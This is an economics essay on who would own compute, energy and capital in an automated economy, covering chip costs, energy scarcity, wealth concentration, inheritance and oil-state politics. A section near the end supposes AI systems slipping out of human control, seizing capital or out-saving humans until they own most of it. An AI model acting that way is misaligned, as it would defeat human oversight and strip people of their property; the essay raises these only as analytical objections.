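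Other companies are starting to collect more of the income. Memory's share of the component costs of AI chips has risen from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent now, according to Epoch. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the market value of chip designers stagnated while that of chip manufacturers, including memory makers, kept rising. Unlike rent from land, the scarcity rent in AI can thus move from one kind of capital to another within a couple of years.

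### China: energy without enough chips

China can expand its electricity supply much more easily than the United States. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that Chinese demand will grow by 5.5 per cent in 2026 and American demand by close to 2 per cent. Rui Ma, an expert on Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres and reported that people there took the availability of energy for granted (Fortune, 2025).

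China's largest data centres nevertheless have far less computing power than those in the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

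The Huawei site cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as in Epoch's American model, but Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Cheap electricity can't make up for this, because electricity is a small part of the cost.

Memory is also Huawei's main problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet Chinese demand (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

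The comparison suggests that chips currently limit AI more than energy does. But China's chip shortage is partly a result of American policy. Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that export controls restrict the most important ways Huawei could increase its output. If China could buy as many chips as it wanted, its ability to build power plants quickly might give it an advantage over the United States.

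### The Gulf: energy as a way to attract capital

The Gulf states are trying to attract data centres with their plentiful oil, gas and sunlight. Spencer and Singh count almost 10 gigawatts of planned projects in the Middle East. The planned gigawatt-scale sites alone would have about ten times the region's existing capacity, but most such sites are at a very early stage.

Cheap energy alone does little to attract data centres. In Epoch's model, free electricity would make a data centre only 7 per cent cheaper. An extra year's wait for chips, or nervous investors demanding a higher return, could easily cancel out that saving. The Gulf's main advantage would be connecting sites sooner, if it can build power plants and grids faster than other regions.

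The 2026 war in the Middle East has increased investors' worries about safety. It has also shown that a natural resource can matter a great deal to the chip industry even when it is a small part of the industry's costs. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and preventing contamination. Nothing else works as well for advanced chips. When attacks stopped most of Qatar's production, manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea had to rely on stocks and other suppliers. If the supply had stopped for years, helium could have become the binding constraint on compute.

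### How easily an economy can save energy

Natural resources earn a small share of world income. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts it at about 5 per cent, close to Trammell and Korinek's estimate. As the growth models showed, whether the share stays small depends on how easily an economy can do without the resource.

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimate this for fossil energy, using American data from 1949 onwards. They combine energy with a bundle of capital and labour in a constant-elasticity formula. The elasticity that best fits year-to-year changes is about 0.02. With a value so close to zero, output is roughly

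Y = min(A × capital–labour bundle, B × energy)

where A measures how productive capital and labour are and B measures how much output each unit of energy supports. If energy supply falls by 10 per cent and B doesn't change, output has to fall by nearly as much.

But B does change. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson calculate A and B for each year from prices and quantities, and find that B grew slowly until the oil shocks of the 1970s and much faster afterwards, while the growth of A slowed. They attribute this to companies moving their research from saving labour and capital to saving energy.

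The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nobody observes B directly, so it also captures changes unrelated to invention. For example, if a country closes its steelworks and imports steel, it uses less energy per dollar of output even though nobody has found a better way to make steel.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Some industry leaders and economists predicted economic collapse if this supply stopped. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) used a model of trade and production to estimate that a sudden stop would reduce German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent.

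The disagreement was mostly about the elasticity of substitution. The table uses the constant-elasticity formula to show how much output falls if an input that accounts for 1 per cent of income becomes scarcer. Gas accounted for roughly that share in Germany before the crisis.

| Elasticity | Loss of output if gas use falls by 20% | If it falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 23% |
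| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A shortage of an input that accounts for a tiny share of income can be disastrous if nothing can replace it, but even limited substitution prevents most of the damage.

Russia cut off gas to Germany in the summer of 2022. Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues (2023), in *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis*, compared actual gas use with what a statistical model predicted from temperature, season and earlier trends. In the second half of 2022, Germans used 23 per cent less gas than predicted. Industry had started saving in September 2021, when prices were already rising, and households followed in March 2022.

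Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) found in *The Power of Substitution* that gas use during the episode fell by about 26 per cent in industry and 17 per cent among households. Germany had only a mild recession. Two of the three had worked on the 2022 forecast, so they were judging their own prediction, but the outcome clearly contradicts the forecasts of collapse, because a loss as large as an elasticity of 0.02 implies would have been obvious.

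This is consistent with the estimate for fossil energy as a whole, because a factory can replace gas with oil or coal much more easily than it can replace all three at once.

Germany also bought gas from other countries, and when its energy-intensive factories cut production, their customers could import chemicals and metals instead. Other countries then used the energy that Germany saved. The world as a whole can't import, so its elasticity is probably lower than Germany's.

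### Applying this to an economy without labour

The measured resource share comes from economies where workers earn most of the income. In the earlier example, labour earns 60 per cent of income, capital 35 and resources 5. If all of labour's share went to capital, resources would still earn 5 per cent. If it were instead split between capital and resources in their existing proportions, resources would earn 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. The second case is more likely if the machines that replace workers need as much energy and material as today's machines do.

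Current waiting times may also be a poor guide to scarcity in a post-labour economy. Grids are slow to build partly because they depend on engineers, electricians and planners, whose work machines would do in such an economy. Permits wouldn't necessarily come any faster. In the second quarter of 2025, concerns about local effects blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion, according to Spencer and Singh. If people keep the right to refuse new power plants and data centres, permits could remain hard to get even if construction becomes cheap.

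The German evidence depends partly on people's willingness to put up with colder homes for a winter. Data centres can also postpone some of their work until electricity is cheaper, which helps with a shortage that lasts for hours but not one that lasts for years.

A long shortage would call for the kind of energy-saving innovation that followed the oil shocks, but greater efficiency reduces total energy use only if demand grows more slowly than efficiency does. The energy AI needs for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because people used AI much more and for more demanding tasks.

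Growing without using more energy would be much harder for the whole economy than for computing. Binder thinks a fully automated economy could double its output every year. If its energy supply were fixed and the elasticity were close to zero, it would have to halve the energy it needs per unit of output every year. Steelmaking and transport have never improved nearly that fast, so such an economy would need to expand its energy supply almost as fast as its output.

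## Records of who owns capital, compute and energy

Existing records of ownership show roughly who could live without a wage at the start of a post-labour economy.

### Household wealth

Trammell puts the Gini coefficient of American incomes, before redistribution, at 0.42 and that of American wealth at 0.75. Trammell originally used 0.83 for wealth, from a report by the bank UBS, but came to suspect an error after the report went offline. Estimates based on the Federal Reserve's survey of families have usually been above 0.8, so 0.75 may be too low.

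Shares are even more concentrated. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans owned 54 per cent of the public shares held by American households. The next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. This is a minimum, although Trammell hesitates to call it one, because averaging holdings within a group can only reduce measured inequality. The figures probably leave out workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts list separately. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

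The latest edition of the survey is the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Median wealth rose by 2 per cent over the three years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). It fell by 23 per cent among the youngest families, while those aged 75 and over became the wealthiest age group. Fewer families owned stocks directly, but the typical direct holding rose by 83 per cent to $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). Part of that rise may be due to people with small holdings selling them.

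The Federal Reserve describes wealth inequality as "little changed". Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects that median wealth in the bottom quarter fell by 56 per cent. Both can be true, because these families own so little that losing half of it hardly affects the national distribution. The same figure casts doubt on Trammell's statement that about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, because if the median family in the bottom quarter still has some wealth, fewer than one family in eight is in that position.

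The Federal Reserve also combines the survey with national accounts to estimate wealth every quarter. dv01, a company that analyses loan data, used these estimates to report that household wealth grew by more than $6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Over 80 per cent of the gain went to the richest fifth, almost entirely because shares and mutual funds rose in value.

Wealth is more unequal in the United States than in other rich countries, but in every country it is more concentrated than income. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest tenth of the world's people own about three quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own about 2 per cent.

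These sources miss some of the wealth at the top. The Federal Reserve excludes people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans from its survey. Offshore accounts are harder to correct for. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Hidden Wealth of Nations* (2015) that about 8 per cent of the world's household financial wealth was in tax havens, and most of it belongs to the very rich.

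### Why a modest house is a poor claim

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and most of it is their own homes. A home saves its owner rent, which is valuable if housing becomes more expensive. But it doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity, so its owner gains little when those industries grow.

Suppose two families have 100,000 dollars each, one in a house and the other in shares that pay 2,000 dollars a year. If dividends grow tenfold, the second family receives 20,000 dollars a year, while the first still has one house.

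In some of the growth models, scarce land makes its owners rich, but most homeowners would gain little from this. Most of the price of a cheap house is for the building and for being near other people. Trammell puts Montana pasture at about $920 an acre, so a quarter-acre plot would be worth $230 as pasture. Even if pasture became a hundred times more valuable, the plot would be worth only $23,000, while the median American house now costs $411,000. Being near other people could also matter less once nobody has to travel to work. Homes by the sea might rise much more in value, but few of them belong to the poorest half.

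### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The table counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined peak speed.

| Owner | Millions of H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
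| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5 | 24% |

The five American companies together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. China's share has fallen. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips, but including them probably wouldn't change the overall result. Researchers cited by Epoch estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, about a tenth of China's recorded total.

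The combined total is more reliable than the split between companies. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI therefore divides the revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

The companies that own chips often rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which the ownership figures leave out.

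While compute is scarce, the companies that rent it out receive much of the income from AI. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between 2026 and 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between 2026 and 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The article also reports that 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. The cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

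### Who owns the AI developers

Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic. When its shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all.

Such percentages depend on which shares one counts. Amazon's stake, worth $161 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, is 14.6 per cent of the shares already issued. It is less than 11 per cent of Lichtenberg's $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic, probably because that valuation includes shares the company may have to issue later.

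Neither Amazon nor Google has a vote in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and no right to any profit. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board.

The founders' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the seven hold about an eighth of the issued shares, and each founder's stake is worth $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Anthropic has also put about 5 per cent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

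Microsoft is OpenAI's largest recorded investor. It held 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, after a restructuring in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), though later share issues may have reduced that percentage. The Japanese investor SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13 per cent, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网 (*软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026).

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation gave out about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 per cent of what it held, so its ownership hasn't yet provided people with much income.

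Valuations of private companies are also less reliable than the share prices of public companies. They are usually based on what a few investors paid in the latest funding round, and nobody knows whether the owner of a large stake could sell it all at that price.

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, which leaves Elon Musk in control. If a company's other shares carry one vote each, a person can hold half the votes with one eleventh of the shares. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have similar arrangements.

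Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Ownership percentages can show who is entitled to a dividend, but the people who control the company decide whether to pay one.

### What ordinary savers hold

Most savers who own part of an AI developer do so through a fund. An index fund holds Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, so it indirectly holds part of Anthropic and OpenAI. To see how much this is worth, suppose that American households owned all of Amazon and Alphabet, in the same proportions as they own public shares in general. The two companies' stakes in Anthropic, worth $308 billion at the offer price, would then break down like this:

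| Americans by wealth | Share of public stocks | Indirect stake in Anthropic per person |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $49,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | $3,900 |
| Next 40% | 6% | $140 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $18 |

Foreign investors own some of these shares, so every figure is too high. Counting workplace pensions would raise some figures, mostly those for the middle of the distribution. But a pension doesn't always give its members a share of the gains. A retired teacher whose employer promised 2,000 dollars a month gets the same amount however well the fund's AI shares do, while someone with an individual retirement account keeps the gain.

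Savers can now buy Anthropic shares directly, but the company sold only about 7 per cent of its issued shares in the initial public offering. Index funds may also hold the shares soon. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), SpaceX's listing was expected to show how new rules for adding companies to stock indices would work.

Much of a company's growth may be over by the time it goes public. Amazon and Google put about $51 billion into Anthropic, including a $10 billion purchase by Google at the offer price, and had a paper gain of about $260 billion when trading began. Amazon and Alphabet shareholders shared in that gain, but most savers couldn't invest in Anthropic itself.

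Trammell calculates that private firms' share of American nonfinancial corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently. The calculation relies on estimated values because private shares have no daily market price. Trammell attributes the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value, and expects it to continue.

### Fuel in the ground and land in the sun

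Fossil fuels and chips have different owners. In *The Oil and Gas Industry in Energy Transitions* (2020), the IEA estimated that the seven largest private oil companies held only 12 per cent of the world's oil and gas reserves, while state-owned companies held more than half. In most countries, oil and gas belong to the state until somebody extracts them. Where a private company has the right to extract them, the government may still collect most of the rent through royalties and taxes, so a list of companies' reserves doesn't show who gets the income.

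The United States is unusual in letting landowners own the minerals under their land and sell them separately from the surface. One family may own the gas under a ranch while another owns the ground above it. If solar power replaces gas, the rent goes to the family that owns the ground instead of the one that owns the gas.

Nearly every place to put a solar panel has an owner. The US federal government owns about 28 per cent of the country's land, including around 80 per cent of sunny Nevada. In China, all land belongs to the state or to rural collectives. Governments already own much of the land that solar farms could use. If that land became scarce, citizens would gain from the rent only if their government passed it on.

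Foreign investors hold only about 3.5 per cent of privately owned American farmland and forest, according to the US Department of Agriculture's register. The register counts leases of ten years or more as well as purchases, so it can include a foreign wind company that rents a field from the American farmer who owns it.

### Power plants and grids

Companies with private shareholders serve about seven in ten American electricity customers. Most of the others buy from cities, co-operatives or public agencies. China's government owns State Grid, which supplies more than a billion people.

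Grids can also have foreign owners. State Grid owns a quarter of REN, which runs Portugal's national electricity grid, and the American company Berkshire Hathaway owns the local network in north-east England and Yorkshire. Foreign owners can take the profits out of the country, even though the grid itself has to stay.

When electricity is scarce, owners of existing power plants can collect a large rent, as in PJM's capacity auctions, but regulators usually limit what grid owners can charge.

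Households own some generating equipment. About a third of Australian homes have solar panels, for example. Tenants and people in flats usually can't install their own, so people who own panels tend to own a house as well.

### Who uses the energy

Energy use is less concentrated than share ownership, but still very unequal. *Large inequality in international and intranational energy footprints* (Oswald, Owen and Steinberger, 2020) covers 86 countries and counts the energy needed to make the goods and services people buy. The half of the population that used the least energy consumed less than 20 per cent of the total, which was less than the top 5 per cent consumed. The average person in the top 5 per cent therefore used more than ten times as much as the average person in the bottom half. Fuel for cars and flights was much more unequally distributed than energy for cooking and heating.

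The study used data from 2011, and poorer countries have since become richer. Even so, about 730 million people still had no electricity in 2024, according to the IEA.

People who use a lot of energy may own none of it. A tenant with an old electric heater may use more electricity than a shareholder in a power company. When the price rises, the tenant loses money and the shareholder gains. Poorer households in rich countries tend to spend a larger share of their income on energy. If the price doubles, a family that spends 10 per cent of its income on energy has to spend another 10 per cent, while a family that spends 2 per cent has to spend another 2 per cent, if neither cuts back.

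## How ownership would shift without new policy

Current ownership records aren't enough to tell who would own capital fifty years into a post-labour economy. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until war or an heir's overspending interrupts it. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel say Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines do all the work.

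### The inequality spiral

Suppose machines already do everything, and four conditions hold:

- everyone faces the same tax rate
- nobody suffers a sudden loss of wealth
- everyone saves the same fraction of their income
- everyone earns the same return

All fortunes then grow at the same pace, so inequality stays at its starting level. Trammell and Patel suggest this could mean a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 for income, because the shares and start-ups that gain most from automation have the most concentrated ownership. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

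Trammell and Patel expect people's saving rates and returns to differ, and small differences compound. Suppose two people own the same amount of capital and both earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests 90 per cent of that income, so their fortune grows by 18 per cent a year. The other reinvests 60 per cent, so theirs grows by 12 per cent. The ratio of the first fortune to the second grows by about 5 per cent a year (1.18/1.12 = 1.054), so after 50 years the first person is about 14 times as rich as the second. The table shows other cases.

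| Faster owner | Slower owner | Ratio of their wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 20%, reinvests 90% | Earns 20%, reinvests 60% | 14 |
| Earns 20%, reinvests 90% | Earns 15%, reinvests 90% | 7 |
| Earns 20%, reinvests 90% | Earns 15%, reinvests 60% | 53 |
| Earns 4%, reinvests 90% | Earns 4%, reinvests 60% | 1.8 |

In an economy that needs workers, the gap tends to correct itself, because adding machines lowers the return on them and raises wages. At a 4 per cent return, as in the last row, the gap hardly opens, and people with no capital can save from their pay.

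Full automation removes both corrections. In the AK model, the return stays at 20 per cent and wages stay flat however many machines savers add. A worker who still had a steady wage, saved 10,000 dollars of it every year and reinvested 90 per cent of the returns would never be richer than somebody who started with 56,000 dollars and reinvested at the same rate.

### Why saving and returns would differ

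Rich people have historically saved a larger share of their income than poor people. Piketty thought this was because the poor have to spend more of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt this explanation, because the very rich also save more than the moderately rich. The spiral doesn't depend on the reason, because people who keep saving more than others for long enough become the rich.

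Returns differ between large and small investors partly because some investments have fixed costs. Checking a private company's technology might cost a million dollars, which is 0.1 per cent of a billion-dollar investment but more than most people own. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010.

Young private companies produce much of each year's growth, and most savers can't invest in them. At present they also create new fortunes, because founders and early employees own part of the company. Trammell and Patel point out that if AI systems found the companies, the gains go to whoever owns the AI and to the large investors who supply the money. Companies would also have less reason to sell shares to the public if the public had little money to invest.

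How much investors risk also affects how fast their wealth grows. Imagine a venture that each year has an even chance of tripling an investor's stake or losing all of it. An investor who puts in everything each year will soon be bankrupt, barring extraordinary luck. One who puts in half doubles their wealth in a good year and halves it in a bad one, so it typically doesn't grow. Putting in a quarter typically produces growth of about 6 per cent a year, and putting in a tenth about 4 per cent.

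The Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, recommends a quarter. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run. Someone who starts far behind can catch up only by taking bigger risks, and will probably lose everything by doing so.

### Inheritance and trusts

Most people today build up capital by saving from their wages, then spend it in retirement while a younger generation saves. Without wages, young people would depend on what their parents gave them. Trammell and Patel note that if parents kept their money until they died, and people lived much longer, someone could be poor for most of their life and extremely rich for the last two or three decades.

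Family fortunes often end when an heir spends the money. In an automated economy the loss would be permanent, because the heir's children couldn't earn it back. Rich families would therefore have a stronger reason to use trusts that pay out slowly and stop heirs from spending the capital.

Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American foundations typically have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. If they earned 20 per cent, they could do this and still grow by about 15 per cent, faster than the owner who reinvests 60 per cent of income.

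### The end of catch-up growth

Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and methods from abroad raised output quickly. When robots can do the work, having workers who lack machines no longer helps a country attract factories. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with, so a country that began with ten times as much as another would stay ten times as rich.

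Foreign companies might still build robot factories in poor countries, but the profits would go to the foreign owners. Poor countries could also try to catch up by using their natural resources, but resources earn only a small share of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's, according to Piketty. This pessimism depends on resources continuing to earn a small share. If a shortage of sunny land came to limit production, a poor desert country that had kept its land could become rich.

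### Concentration when everyone saves alike

Automation can concentrate wealth even if the rich neither save more nor invest better, as Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, show. In their basic model, all households earn the same return and follow the same saving rule. Each has a yearly chance p of losing its whole fortune, perhaps because an heir spends it or an investment becomes worthless. It then has to start again from wages. The return on wealth settles at

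r = ρ + pσα

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, σ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. When capital matters more, surviving fortunes have to grow faster to replace those that disappear, and households save enough for this only if the return is higher.

A fortune that escapes disaster grows at pα a year. Wealth therefore follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large fortunes make up much of the total. If all households earn the same wage, the richest fraction q owns q^(1 − α) of all wealth, including the value of future wages. The richest 1 per cent own 2.5 per cent of the total when α is 0.2, 10 per cent when it is 0.5 and 63 per cent when it is 0.9. As α approaches one, their share approaches 100 per cent.

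Unlike the spiral, this process settles at a fixed level of inequality for any α below one, because unlucky rich households keep dropping back to the start. That level is extreme in a nearly post-labour economy because households restart from a wage that is tiny compared with existing fortunes. Heirs who overspend therefore do little to spread wealth once wages are negligible.

Moll and colleagues also apply a fuller model, with risky investments, to the United States since 1980. They measure inequality at the top on a scale from zero (none) to one (the very richest receive everything). In the model, the automation of routine jobs raises this measure for income from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75 per cent of the rise that other economists have estimated. However, they choose the amount of automation so that it explains the entire fall in labour's share of income. If the share fell partly for other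 reasons, automation explains less of the inequality. They also estimate that investors' overall return rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, which fits their prediction about returns better than the fall in interest on government bonds does.

### What could slow the spiral

Scarce land or energy would lower the return on machines and slow compounding. If the return were 4 per cent, the owner who reinvests 90 per cent would need about 224 years to get 14 times ahead. But rich savers can buy land as well as machines. Trammell and Patel presume that natural resources will eventually earn nearly all income. Scarcity would then change which assets make people rich, but people with neither land nor machines would still fall behind.

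Cheaper access to investment would help more directly. AI could make private companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, which would narrow the gap in returns. Trammell and Patel accept this possibility but doubt that the gap would disappear. Even if it did, unequal saving alone would produce the 14-fold difference.

The investor Garry Tan objected that open markets would do more for people than redistribution. Zvi, who usually favours free markets, replied that falling prices don't save a person who has no wage and too little capital. Competition can reduce a company's profits to a normal return, but that return still goes to the owners of capital.

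Charity could prevent poverty at little cost in a very rich economy. If average income were a million dollars a year and 80 per cent of people had no income, giving each of them 50,000 dollars would take 4 per cent of all income. Sustaining the donations would be harder, because giving slows the growth of the donor's wealth. Suppose an owner who would otherwise reinvest 90 per cent of a 20 per cent return gives away a tenth of that income and reinvests 80 per cent. After 50 years, an owner who started with the same wealth and gave nothing would have 2.4 times as much. Generous people would control a shrinking share of wealth unless they set up foundations that kept most of their capital invested.

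### Whether the owners could keep what they own

Zvi mainly objects that the essay takes secure human ownership for granted. For ownership to be secure, people would have to keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves, and the law would have to protect fortunes of unlimited size. Either condition could fail. A government or an AI system might take the capital and would not necessarily distribute it more equally.

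People could also lose most of the capital without any theft. If the law let AI systems own property, an AI that spent nothing could reinvest all its income. If it started with as much capital as the person who reinvests 90 per cent, it would own 2.3 times as much after 50 years. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning about patient savers, AI systems could therefore end up owning most of the capital instead of today's rich families.

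Barring AI systems from owning property might not be enough. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that rapid change would create new kinds of capital that people wouldn't understand well enough to invest in. AI systems would understand it better, and could end up with nearly everything. An index fund protects people from bad investment choices only if the most valuable new assets are in the index.

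Trammell and Patel describe what happens if AI helps to make the world stable and owners keep their property, so these objections don't refute their argument. But they do make the forecast about the heirs of today's investors much less certain, because it depends on both conditions lasting for generations.

### Whether relative wealth matters

In the two-owner example, the slower saver still becomes about 290 times richer in 50 years. Zvi would happily accept a thousandfold increase in wealth, along with an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. Zvi also cites a recent meta-analysis which found that economic inequality doesn't equate to poor well-being or mental health. Patel, however, finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone is rich.

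The economist Tom Holden argues that differences in consumption matter, but not differences in wealth. The distinction is important for the first 26 years, when the slower saver consumes more but has less wealth, because they spend 8 per cent of their fortune each year and the faster saver spends only 2 per cent. After that, the faster saver both consumes more and has more wealth.

However rich everyone is, who gets scarce things depends on relative spending. The slower saver's share of the pair's spending falls from 80 per cent at first to 23 per cent after 50 years. Both can afford far more robots than before, but if they want the same beach, the slower saver is likely to be outbid. People who start with nothing don't benefit from compounding, so whether everyone becomes rich depends on transfers as well as growth.

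Wealth can also buy political influence. Paul Graham, an investor whom Zvi quotes, used to say that technology billionaires didn't use their money this way, but no longer thinks this is true of all of them. A rich minority with enough influence could block taxes that would limit its wealth.

### The intelligence curse

Governments might also have less reason to help their citizens. Drago and Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse (2025) that governments invest in people partly because productive people pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, spending on schools and welfare would no longer pay for itself, and governments would be tempted to neglect both. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed.

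Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine think that if corporate taxes' share rose towards those levels, it would be a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

They expect AI to be worse than oil. AI doesn't run out, so governments have little reason to develop other industries, and it can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might also fall behind one that didn't.

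### What happened in oil states

Oil seems to help dictators stay in power. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2008. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy. Sceptics suspect the reverse, that bad governments pump more oil. Ross answers that companies avoid investing under bad governments, which should lower oil production in those countries.

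Oil's effect on existing democracies is less clear. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, and others find no effect. These findings are more relevant to AI than the evidence on dictatorships, since the leading AI companies are mostly American. Norway was already a stable democracy with competent officials when it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth.

Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, use a natural experiment to test whether the political effects of oil money depend on institutions. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities by a formula based on location, population and oil prices, which local politicians can't influence. Across roughly 950 municipalities, the money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where courts, legislatures and auditors were weak. In those places, incumbents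 spent more on public jobs, administration and campaigns. This differs from neglect because the politicians still needed votes.

Dictators also differ in how much they share. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

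Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to the threat of revolution. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they spent oil money on welfare to weaken its support. Comparing countries worldwide, Eibl and Hertog find that secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in those that hadn't.

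The evidence therefore shows that governments with easy revenue don't always neglect their people. It is less reassuring about a post-labour economy, because no oil state has been able to run its army and government without people. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. The pressure that worked in Oman would then disappear, though this hasn't been tested in any oil state.

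### Whether democracy could survive

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Some scholars believe democracy spread because industry made workers powerful, and would fade if workers lost that power. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to do damage, and that this ability might stay widespread. Their extreme example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay. They don't recommend blackmail, and they hope societies can find safer ways to give people a say. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

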